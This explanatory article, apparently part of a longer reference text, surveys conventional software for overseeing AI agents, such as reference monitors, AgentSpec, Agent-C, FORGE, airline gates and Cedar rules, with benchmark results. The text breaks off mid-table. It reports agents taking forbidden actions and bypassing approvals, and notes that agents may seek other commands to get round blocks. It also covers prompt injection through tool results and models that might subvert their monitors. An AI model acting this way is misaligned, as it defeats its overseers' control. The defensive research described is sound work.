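# Conventional software as a means of overseeing AI systems

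## What conventional oversight software is and why people want it

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and stepping in when it does something wrong. The checking can be done by people, a second AI system, or ordinary software. Software tools for this include a program that compares every action with a list of rules, an isolated machine with no internet access, a log that nobody can edit undetected, and a checker that accepts a proof only if each step follows. Most of these tools are older than modern AI. They come from computer security and software engineering, where they guarded against human users and buggy programs. They appeal because people can read the code and work out what it will do, but somebody has to write down beforehand what counts as wrong.

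### More than people can read

The systems that most need watching are agents, which are language models that act in steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 16,500 people working full time for the month.

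Anthropic does not attempt this. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that every action goes through automated screening before it runs. The screening blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. A separate system later reviews the agents' activity and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions got through. Neither Mint nor Soni specifies whether a learned model or a set of rules does the screening.

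More human reviewers would help only up to a point. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. It also reported that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, was processing 275 million commits (saved sets of code changes) a week, compared with roughly a billion in all of 2025. Reviewers also need to understand the code, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that when a language model changes code in a complex system, even its developers often cannot tell what the change will do. According to the paper, tests or formal guarantees can cover such code, but a person monitoring the changes adds little.

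### Letting a second model do the reading

The obvious alternative to conventional software is an AI-based monitor, a learned model that evaluates another model's actions or reasoning. It works as fast as the agents do and isn't subject to boredom, as a human reviewer is. Unlike conventional software, it can also handle situations nobody wrote a rule for, because it can follow instructions as loose as "flag anything the user would object to".

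One weakness of a language-model monitor is that text can mislead it. Some of what it reads comes from the agent it is monitoring or from strangers' web pages, and a language model has no hard barrier between material to judge and instructions to follow. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) already discussed the possibility that models would learn to subvert their monitors, and cited early evidence suggesting they might.

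The other weakness is that the monitor may share the errors of the model it watches. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes a harmful step in one task out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one harmful step in 100. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's mistakes, harm goes unnoticed in one task out of 100,000. If the monitor can't detect exactly the kinds of mistakes the agent makes, harm goes unnoticed in one task out of 1,000, the same rate as with no monitor.

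Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes grew more alike as capability rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. That measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to the truth and any good model would be more likely to pick them. Both papers also predate the current models, and choosing the same wrong answer on a test is different from missing the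 same attack, so the size of the effect in live monitoring is an open question. The findings are still a concern because the most convenient monitor for a company's model is usually another of its own models.

Using one AI model to monitor another doesn't remove the problem of oversight, because the monitor needs checking too. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends models as judges for several kinds of test, but adds that each use needs its own validation and continuing oversight.

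### What counts as conventional

The behaviour of conventional software comes from code that people can inspect, not from training on data. Its mistakes come from the people who wrote its rules and probably differ from those of a language model. This difference is a reason to want conventional software for oversight even where it catches fewer problems than a language model would.

A regular-expression filter clearly fits the definition. It searches text for matches to a pattern that describes a set of strings. InformationWeek's *How to Monitor AI with AI* mentions a business that does not want its chatbot to name a competitor. Someone can list the competitors' names, and the filter holds back any reply that contains one. It will miss misspellings, and if a competitor is Apple, it may hold back a recipe for apple pie, but anyone can predict both failures from the list.

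A trained classifier does not count as conventional software. The same article mentions guardrails against violence, for which a word list works badly because news reports are full of violent words and many threats contain none. So people label many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical weights until its outputs fit the labels. People can read the code that runs the classifier, but the weights determine which messages it flags, and nobody can learn why by reading the weights.

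Rules that a language model drafts and an ordinary program then applies count as mixed. No model runs during the check, so the agent cannot get past the check by persuasion, but if the model misread something when drafting the rules, the error stays until a person finds it. Small learned programs are also hard to classify. Zulfikar Ramzan of the security company Aura, quoted in InformationWeek, says that understanding a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) doesn't take a doctorate. Even so, a tree produced by training falls outside the definition of conventional software. If someone reads the tree, agrees with it and copies its branches into code, the result is mixed.

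A rule that people can inspect may still be the wrong one, and people write many rules only after something has gone wrong. In a medical scenario from *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, a rare word fragment, repeated many times in one patient's notes, triggers biased language in a model's summary. The remedy is to filter the input to every summarisation task, which is easy once somebody knows about the fragment.

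### An agent tidies a folder

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a Downloads folder. The language model cannot touch the files directly. It sends requests to programs that can, and each request to run a named tool with given arguments is a tool call. One run might contain these:

1. list the files in Downloads
2. move march.pdf to Invoices
3. delete setup.tmp
4. delete thesis-old.docx

A run's trace is the ordered record of its events. A policy is a rule that states which actions or traces are acceptable, precisely enough for a program to apply it. "Don't delete a file that changed in the last thirty days" is a policy, because a program can apply it to a single tool call by checking the date the file last changed. "Don't delete anything important" is not precise enough, because a program can't look up whether something is important. Some policies require the trace. For example, to apply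 "delete a file only after copying it to the backup disk", a program has to check what happened earlier in the run.

Under the thirty-day rule, the third call fails if setup.tmp is junk that an installer left yesterday. This is a false positive, a harmless event that the check flags, and somebody has to spend time on it. The fourth call passes if the thesis last changed two years ago, even if this is the only surviving copy. This is a false negative, a harmful event that the check misses.

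The second call can involve a worse false negative. If Invoices already contains a different march.pdf, the move may overwrite it, destroying that file without using the delete tool. Whoever wrote the rule had the delete tool in mind. Another rule about moves would catch this case, but it would also produce more false positives and would do nothing about the next tool that can destroy a file indirectly.

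### Observing, blocking and recording

A program that sits between the agent and the files can observe the tool calls, block some of them, or record them for later. People tend to call all of this oversight, but Manheim and Homewood usefully distinguish oversight from control and call the two together supervision. Control operates before or during the activity and aims to prevent failures, for example by blocking a deletion. Oversight is either a matter of governance and policy or comes after the fact, as when someone reviews the log. It mostly detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people a reason to do better. Both depend on observation, and Manheim and Homewood regard detecting failures as the one ability every form of oversight needs.

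After-the-fact oversight, such as reviewing logs, can repair only reversible harm, as when a bank catches a fraud in time to undo the transaction. Otherwise, it can help prevent a repeat. Anomaly detection falls between prevention and after-the-fact oversight. The software raises an alert, and a person may then step in, but only if a control for doing so already exists.

Blocking has a different limit, because somebody must define the forbidden thing in advance or judge it on the spot. This works for a fuel injection pump, where engineers know the system and can list the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood group programmed constraints, rule-based limits, sandboxes (isolated computing environments that limit what code inside them can reach) and formal verification under technical control. They say this control requires a fully specified environment, a model of the world that supports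 proofs, and enough observation. It can fail through gaps in the specification, breakdown of the control system, or an adversary who gets round it. They advise against relying on either control or oversight for many future autonomous systems, whose risks nobody can list in advance.

This is a serious objection to expecting much from conventional software. A partial answer is that the rules only need to describe what the agent can reach, not the agent itself. An agent that can only list, move and delete files in one folder has few possible actions, however inventive the model behind it. This answer weakens as the tools become more general, and there is hardly any limit on what an agent can do with an unrestricted shell.

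### The reference monitor and the trusted base

Computer security researchers have long asked where to put a check and what makes it reliable. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The hardest threat to handle was a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs, because he could search the operating system for flaws and take control of it. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and so much of the code was fully privileged that a mistake almost anywhere could compromise the entire system. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate all of that code. Restricting users to fixed queries reduced the danger but did not eliminate it. An AI agent with shell access is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user,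 since it also has legitimate access and can write programs.

The remedy was a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user has permission for that specific kind of use, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor.

- It must be tamper-proof. If the folder agent can edit the file that holds the thirty-day rule, the rule is worth nothing.
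- Every action must pass through it. A check on the delete tool fails this test when the agent also has a shell that can delete files.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct.

Anderson added that such a mechanism only confines programs, and that a separate formal model must define security. A checkpoint that enforces the thirty-day rule perfectly would still allow the thesis to be deleted, because the rule permits it.

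The requirement of smallness comes from the idea of a trusted base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a safeguard to hold. The safeguard holds even if everything outside the base is faulty or hostile. Weissman, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, described building the security mechanism as an isolated part of the system so that people could scrutinise it closely. Anderson likewise expected that only a small part of an operating system would need to be shown to be correct.

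With agents, the hope is to keep the language model outside the trusted computing base, so that the safeguard does not depend on the model being trustworthy. If an AI-based monitor makes the decision at the checkpoint, its weights become part of the base, and nobody knows how to verify weights in the way Anderson had in mind. A conventional check avoids this problem, but even a twenty-line rule has a base that includes a programming language, an operating system and a processor, and a flaw in any of them can undo the rule.

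The same questions apply to tools as different as a file rule and a proof checker: what does the tool observe, what can it decide from that, who writes the rule, and how does it fail, especially when a model does something nobody foresaw? The thirty-day rule observes the name of the tool being called, the location of a file and a date, and it can allow or refuse one call. The owner of the folder writes it, probably in a minute. It fails on the old thesis and the overwritten invoice, and nobody gets an alert in either case.

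## AgentSpec: rules that check an agent's actions before they run

A program that enforces the thirty-day rule on the folder agent has to step in after the model decides to delete a file but before the file is deleted. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a general version of such a program. AgentSpec consists of a small language for writing rules and software that applies them while an agent runs.

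### One rule and one tool call

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that makes the software consult the rule, such as an attempt to use a certain tool. The check is a list of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. If every predicate comes out true, the software carries out the enforcement. This rule is for an agent with access to a bank account:

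```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule concerns transfers to people outside the family.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob $100. The language model picks the transfer tool and fills in an account and an amount. AgentSpec plugs into LangChain, a framework for building agents, which runs them in a loop. The model plans an action, the framework carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. AgentSpec intercepts the function that advances this loop, so it can check the transfer before it runs. It matches the request to the trigger and runs the predicate. If the account belongs to the user's son Bob, the transfer goes ahead. If the model has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob, the loop pauses until the user approves or cancels the transfer.

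The rule is short because most of the logic is in `is_to_family_member`. Someone has to write that function in Python and keep a list of the family's accounts. The rule doesn't check the amount, so a transfer of $10,000 to the son would pass.

AgentSpec can also check its rules after an action has produced a result, or when the agent signals that its task is finished. When a rule is violated, AgentSpec can do more than ask the user. It can stop the run, carry out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or report the violation to the language model, which then generates another action. This last option is only partly conventional, because ordinary code detects the violation but a learned model selects the response.

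### Results for code, household robots and driving

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write and run Python, agents that direct a robot arm around a home, and Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The code tests came from RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky instructions in 25 categories. The household tests came from SafeAgentBench, which includes tasks such as pouring water onto a laptop. The driving tests were eight scenarios in which the car broke a traffic law, crashed or got stuck.

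The paper dates from early 2025, so the models behind its agents, which it does not name, must be at least a year and a half old. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, wrote a second set of rules for comparison.

| | Code | Household | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky test cases | 750 | 250 | 8 |
| Hand-written rules | 25 | 12 | 6 |
| Result with hand-written rules | 333 of 422 planned runs flagged | no hazardous task completed | all scenarios lawful |
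| Result with o1's rules | 87.26% of risky code caught | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall | 5 of 8 scenarios lawful |
| Average time to evaluate predicates | 2.83 ms | 1.11 ms | not reported |

AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of 422 code runs, or 79%, but according to the abstract it prevents over 90% of unsafe code runs. The higher figure presumably excludes two of the 25 categories, where the agent hadn't written the bug that the instruction asked for and there was nothing to catch. Without those two categories, the share is 91%. Most of the other misses were side-channel vulnerabilities (code that leaks a secret indirectly, for example through its timing), where the rules flagged 3 of 25 runs.

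The researchers then reviewed the flagged code as a user would, judged 58 of the 333 runs harmless and let them go ahead. About one interruption in six was therefore a false positive, even though every instruction in the test was risky. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a working programmer would have to stop and approve code.

In the household test, the agent completed 58.62% of the safe tasks without rules and 54.26% with them, a modest loss. Without rules, it also completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. A single rule about pouring covered 96 of the hazards. Before the robot pours, a predicate checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, which includes houseplants but not laptops.

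These are good results for dangers that somebody has already described. The researchers wrote the code and household rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. They held back nine tenths of the code and household cases for testing, which guards against rules that fit only a few examples. But the held-back cases belonged to the same categories, so the tests are weak evidence of how the rules would handle a danger that nobody had listed.

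The delay is negligible compared with the average run times of 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.82 seconds for the household agent. If a rule requires a person's approval, the delay lasts as long as that person takes to respond.

The rules that o1 wrote did worse than the hand-written ones in the household and driving tests. The two code figures are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are risky, and recall is the share of risky cases that the rules flag. The paper's results table presents the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, but that can't be right if recall was 70.96%. More plausibly, the recall figure is correct and o1's household rules missed about three hazards in ten.

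Some of the failures seem to come from interpreting instructions or examples too literally. Given examples of certain configuration files, o1 protected those files but not similar ones. It turned a vague guideline about pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. In the driving test, its rule stopped the car suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following distance.

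### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Better rules would help with many of these failures, but rules of this kind cannot enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs.

The monitor has to decide whether a trace is acceptable during the run, when it has seen only the beginning. If that beginning could still lead to an acceptable trace, the monitor has no grounds for stopping the run. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every unacceptable trace contains a point of no return, after which nothing the agent does could make the trace acceptable. In symbols, with P as the set of acceptable traces:

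if σ is not in P, then some finite beginning b of σ has no continuation in P

Policies with this feature, called safety properties, require that something never happens. Basin (2012) summarises the theorem as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* apply the theorem to Anderson's reference monitor, which can reject a run only for what has happened in it so far.

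The monitor can enforce the rule "Never delete a file before copying it to the backup disk." It records which files the agent has copied and blocks any attempt to delete another file, since that deletion would irreversibly break the rule.

Checking an agent's actions before they run can't enforce the policy "Answer every customer's complaint eventually," because an agent that hasn't answered after a week might still do so. Some secrecy policies can't be enforced this way for a different reason. Whether an agent's emails reveal anything about a salary file depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and the trace of one run doesn't show that.

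The theorem covers monitors that can only watch and halt. AgentSpec can also insert actions, so a rule that runs when the agent finishes could close any file the agent left open. That works because the rule's author knows in advance how to close a file, whereas nobody can write the right answer to a complaint before it arrives. The usual compromise is a deadline, since software can't make the agent write a good reply but can detect that an hour has passed without one.

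### Rules about order

Many real policies concern the order of events. A shop's customer-service agent should confirm who a customer is before it looks up an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a system called Agent-C for such rules. Its language has words such as Before and After, and the identity rule comes out roughly like this:

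for every time t at which the agent looks up order x, there is an earlier time t′ at which it looked up a user and the result was the owner of x

The rule compares the result of the user lookup with the shop's record of who owns the order, so a customer who has confirmed her identity still can't see somebody else's purchases. Another rule, which also uses the shop's records, sends a refund to the original payment method or a gift card.

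When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It passes these to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error.

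Schneider's limit applies to Agent-C's After rules. For example, a rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. While the run continues, Agent-C has no basis for rejecting any action under this rule, because the agent could still close the file later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can only mark the ending as an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and added 34 conversations in which the customer wants something forbidden. With Agent-C, every run followed the policies. Open-weight Qwen3 models followed them in 38% of runs without a safeguard, 74% with an AI-based monitor called DynaGuard, and 82% with AgentSpec. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, averaged 81% without a safeguard. In the added retail conversations, Sonnet 4.5 without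 a safeguard carried out the forbidden task 29% of the time.

Agent-C releases only calls that are compatible with its formulas, so its perfect score is not very surprising. Still, the score suggests that formulas can capture the policies of a retail or airline help desk. AgentSpec's lower score may be partly due to how Kamath and colleagues wrote its rules. An AgentSpec predicate can receive the whole run so far, so a carefully written one could search it for an earlier identity check.

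Sonnet 4.5 also completed more of the ordinary retail tasks with Agent-C (80.5%) than without it (76.5%). Some of that gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task that the agent completes by breaking a policy. But Agent-C slowed the agent down. With the largest Qwen3 model, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard.

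### Rules about several agents

An ordered list of events is not enough to enforce rules when several agents work at once. Suppose a supervisor approves agent A's access to a medical database, and then agent B queries it. A rule that requires an earlier approval in the combined log would allow B's query, even though the supervisor approved only A.

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) deals with this by replacing the list with a graph. Its system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result as a point, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have contributed to it. B's query has no path back to A's approval, so the rule blocks it. The graph can also record which sources a piece of data came from (its provenance). The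 rules are written in a variant of Datalog, a language of if-then statements whose evaluation always finishes, so a badly written rule can't leave the agent waiting forever.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system in which several agents consult US drug labels to assess whether a type of drug is linked to a health outcome. Each agent session was supposed to get approval before reading the labels. When this rule was only in the prompt, agents running on GPT-4.1 read the labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE, they never did so. It blocked 40 attempts and returned an explanation, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE, and the average trial time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with it.

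They also used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. Gemini's airline score, however, fell slightly. A typical check took less than a millisecond.

FORGE guarantees compliance if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The first condition is Anderson's requirement that nothing bypass the checkpoint. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, but not code that opens a network connection in some other way. The policy also has to be complete before the run starts, because FORGE does not infer from a user's request what the user would want to forbid.

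### Many actions, one effect

Even if FORGE's two conditions hold and the software applies every rule perfectly, the agent can still cause harm, as with the overwritten invoice, because the rules refer to actions rather than the effects people care about. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a command such as `rm`, which removes files on Unix-like systems. That search would miss deletions made with Python's own functions.

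The gap is small for an airline agent that has only one tool for cancelling reservations, because a rule about that tool is in practice a rule about cancellations. This is probably a large part of why Agent-C and FORGE did so well in customer service. But the coding agent's tool is a Python interpreter, and each tool call contains an entire program. The trigger fires every time, whatever the program does, so the rule depends entirely on predicates that try to work out from the program's text what it will do. One of AgentSpec's predicates checks whether a program contacts an untrusted website. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would make this check more accurate.

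A rule can sometimes examine the effect more directly. Agent-C's refund rule compares the proposed payment method with the one on record. The driving rules respond to the measured distance to the car in front, whichever manoeuvre brought the cars close together. Such rules need a reliable measurement of what people care about, early enough to act on. Distance to another car meets both conditions. But checking whether a thesis has been deleted is too late unless there is a backup.

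Capable agents probably make the gap worse, even when they don't intend to evade a rule. In MALADE, a blocked agent read the explanation and took the approved route, as its designers wanted. But an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to its task may look for another command with the same result, and if no rule covers that command, the harm still happens.

### Reversing the default

The usual reply is to list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. An allow-list blocks actions that nobody thought of, which a block-list would let through. A FORGE policy can contain both allow and deny rules. Deny rules override allow rules, and a default setting covers actions that match neither.

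Allow-lists produce false positives, since most unlisted actions are harmless. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool results contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The safeguard combined conventional software with a language model, which chose the permitted tools based on each user's request. The allow-list cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 3.1%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 83.7% to 73.4%, a loss of roughly one in eight of the tasks it could otherwise do.

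In those runs the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. Without the reminder, the allow-list reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to 4.2%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.0% to 72.4%. In the attacked runs, though, the agent completed 63.5% of its users' tasks with the list and 56.9% without it, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it. Whether an allow-list makes an agent less useful therefore depends partly on how often it is attacked.

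Losing one task in eight may be acceptable for a bank transfer or a hospital database. It's harder to justify for an assistant that mostly sorts files, and its user would be tempted to keep adding permissions until the list excluded very little.

An allow-list of tools doesn't remove the gap between actions and effects either. An agent whose task is to send an email needs the email tool, but permission to use it doesn't restrict who receives the message or what it contains. Lists of permitted arguments, such as approved recipients, help, but somebody has to maintain them. The household robot's list of things that may get wet is one example, and the robot couldn't fill a bucket until someone added buckets to it. For a Python interpreter or an unrestricted shell, a list of tools must either permit every program the agent might write or prevent it from programming at all.

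## Turning a written company policy into code

Somebody has to write the rules that a system like AgentSpec applies. Most companies already have a written policy, but it is prose for employees and much less precise than a rule a program can apply. The easy way to use it with an agent is to paste it into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Turning the policy into code takes more work, and some sentences can't be coded at all.

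### Sorting five sentences

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent works under this policy:

1. Refund an order only within 30 days of delivery.
2. Confirm the customer's identity before opening an order.
3. Get the customer's explicit agreement before cancelling an order.
4. Replace an item free of charge if it arrived damaged.
5. Treat every customer fairly.

A program can apply sentence 1 using the shop's database, by counting the days since delivery and comparing the result with 30. Someone still has to decide what happens when an order arrives in two parcels a week apart.

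Sentence 2 is about the order of events, so the program looks for a successful identity check earlier in the trace, as Agent-C does.

Sentence 3 also requires one event to come before another, but the earlier event is something the customer said. A program can search the chat for "yes", but it won't reliably interpret "yes, if the shoes stay in the order". The shop can avoid this problem by adding a button that names the order and records the click. The program can then check sentence 3 the same way it checks sentence 2.

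Sentence 4 depends on judgement because the database doesn't record the item's condition. A program can check that the customer sent a photo, but not whether the courier or the customer broke the vase.

Sentence 5 is the hardest. Nobody has said what "fairly" means, and fairness partly depends on how the shop treats other customers in similar cases, which the trace of one run doesn't show. The shop could compare refund rates between groups of customers every month, which might reveal unfairness afterwards but wouldn't settle which refund the agent should make today.

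In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) divided the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy into those about the arguments of a tool call and those about the process. They also marked which process requirements depended on the dialogue or on an earlier lookup.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety and security requirements of three agent benchmarks and judged that conventional checks could enforce 74% of them, which gives a rough idea of how much a program can check. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call.

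The share is probably lower for an ordinary company policy. The researchers wrote one of the three policies themselves, because its benchmark had none. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Some only gave goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The few benchmarks with verifiable rules all concerned agents with a narrow job, which is at least encouraging for shops and airlines that use such agents.

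### Four checks on an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a handful of simple checks on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools allow actions that the airline's policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, may check only that a reservation exists before cancelling it. The agent gets no error and may tell the customer that everything went well. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

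The researchers wrote four short Python functions, which they call gates. Before a tool call changes any data, the gates read the proposed call and the current database.

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, booking time, insurance and any flights already taken make the reservation eligible.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that charge the wrong price for bags or remove bags against the policy.
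- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked at in the current session.

When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so a bug in a gate can let a violation through.

GPT-4o mini attempted all 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without them, while GPT-4.1 played the customer. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 15 attempts per task. They also tried GPT-5.2 as the agent and ran two tests in which they expected the gates to add little.

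| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 attempts per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all 5 attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 attempts per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Eight retail tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| BFCL, a test of tool use | 52.5% | 51.0% |

In the first test, the gates blocked 132 calls in 83 of the 250 runs. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. GPT-5.2 triggered a gate in only 43 of 250 runs, but its success on the affected tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because the researchers didn't repeat the test and the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

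### Why a refusal can complete a task

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions helps it complete more tasks on τ²-bench because the benchmark checks the final state of the database. A wrongly cancelled booking usually makes that state permanently wrong. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the database stays correct and the agent can look for a permitted solution. In some tasks the right outcome is to leave the booking alone, so the block achieves most of what the task requires.

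In one especially clear example, the customer tells a false story to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates solved the task in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without gates solved it at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking record, so the story doesn't affect it.

Part of the gain could come from the explanation the agent receives, since a prompt to think again might help even without a real check. Reddy and colleagues didn't separate the two effects. *Think Before You Act* (2026) offers some evidence from the same airline tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, sending every change back once without checking it left success at 50%, while checks written in code raised it to 68%. But these figures come from one attempt per task, and for another model, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back helped as much as the full system of checks.

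The gates failed to help in several ways. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which gates fired. The retail tools already refuse most forbidden changes, so the retail gates duplicated existing checks. A coding error also made these gates block corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. In BFCL, the gate never fired in 200 tasks.

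The gates also varied a lot in accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the correct solutions, they found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, but the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. They attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. In their own test, however, removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a 12-point gain.

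They also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the repeat run guards against lucky attempts but not against a set of tasks that happened to favor the gates. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks where this kind of violation was common. A company whose customers rarely ask for forbidden things should expect a much smaller gain.

### Drafting rules in Cedar

Four gates are easy to write by hand, but a long policy may need dozens. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have a language model draft them. Policy-as-code means keeping rules in files that a program applies and that people can read, test and revise like other software. Mondl and colleagues use Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. The shop's refund rule could look like this in Cedar:

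```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund_order",
  resource
)
when { context.days_since_delivery > 30 };
```

The pipeline combines conventional software with language models:

1. Ordinary code reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and generates a schema, which lists the actions and data that a rule may mention.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the written policy, and drafts the rules.
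3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, rules that conflict and rules that have no effect. The errors go back to the model, which gets up to three more tries.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the meaning of the prose.
5. Once the rules are final, the Cedar engine applies them to each tool call without a model. If the engine fails, it blocks the call, the opposite of what Reddy and colleagues chose.

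The conventional checks in step 3 would accept a rule that allows refunds for 60 days, because the rule is well formed. Only step 4 compares the rules with the policy's meaning. The judge in that step comes from the same model family as the drafter, so both may misread a sentence in the same way.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one that Hong and colleagues had written for it with help from GPT-5.2. The policy contains 88 rules, of which Hong and colleagues had coded 23 by hand. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 translate some restrictions that appear in Hong's code but not in the written policy. They then replayed recorded runs to see which the Cedar rules would have blocked.

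In 300 runs where the hand-written checks were already active, the Cedar rules blocked 167, or 56%. Mondl and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that their pipeline covers more of the policy than the hand-written code. But the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and these runs were the benchmark's ordinary tasks, not attacks. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change. The recorded runs probably included neither step. A live agent might have responded to the block by asking for confirmation, but replaying recorded runs can't test this. The test measured how much of the policy the rules cover, so it's still unclear how much work an agent could do under them.

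This matters because Mondl and colleagues found in field tests that people tend to write rules that are too strict when the stakes are high. These rules make the agent much less useful, so developers turn the protection off entirely.

Another limit is that Cedar is stateless, meaning it evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. This is fine for the 30-day rule, but to enforce "confirm identity first", another program has to record the identity check and pass it to Cedar as a fact. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

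### Matching sentences to mechanisms

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies by how precisely they are defined and how reliably the chosen mechanism enforces them. Conventional software gives hard enforcement, which produces the same result every time, while a learned model gives soft enforcement, which may fail. She counts five regions in this space, but her text describes only four. The shop's sentences fit into these regions as follows.

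| Region | Definition and enforcement | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Precise rule, hard enforcement | The refund deadline, the identity check, and cancellation with a button |
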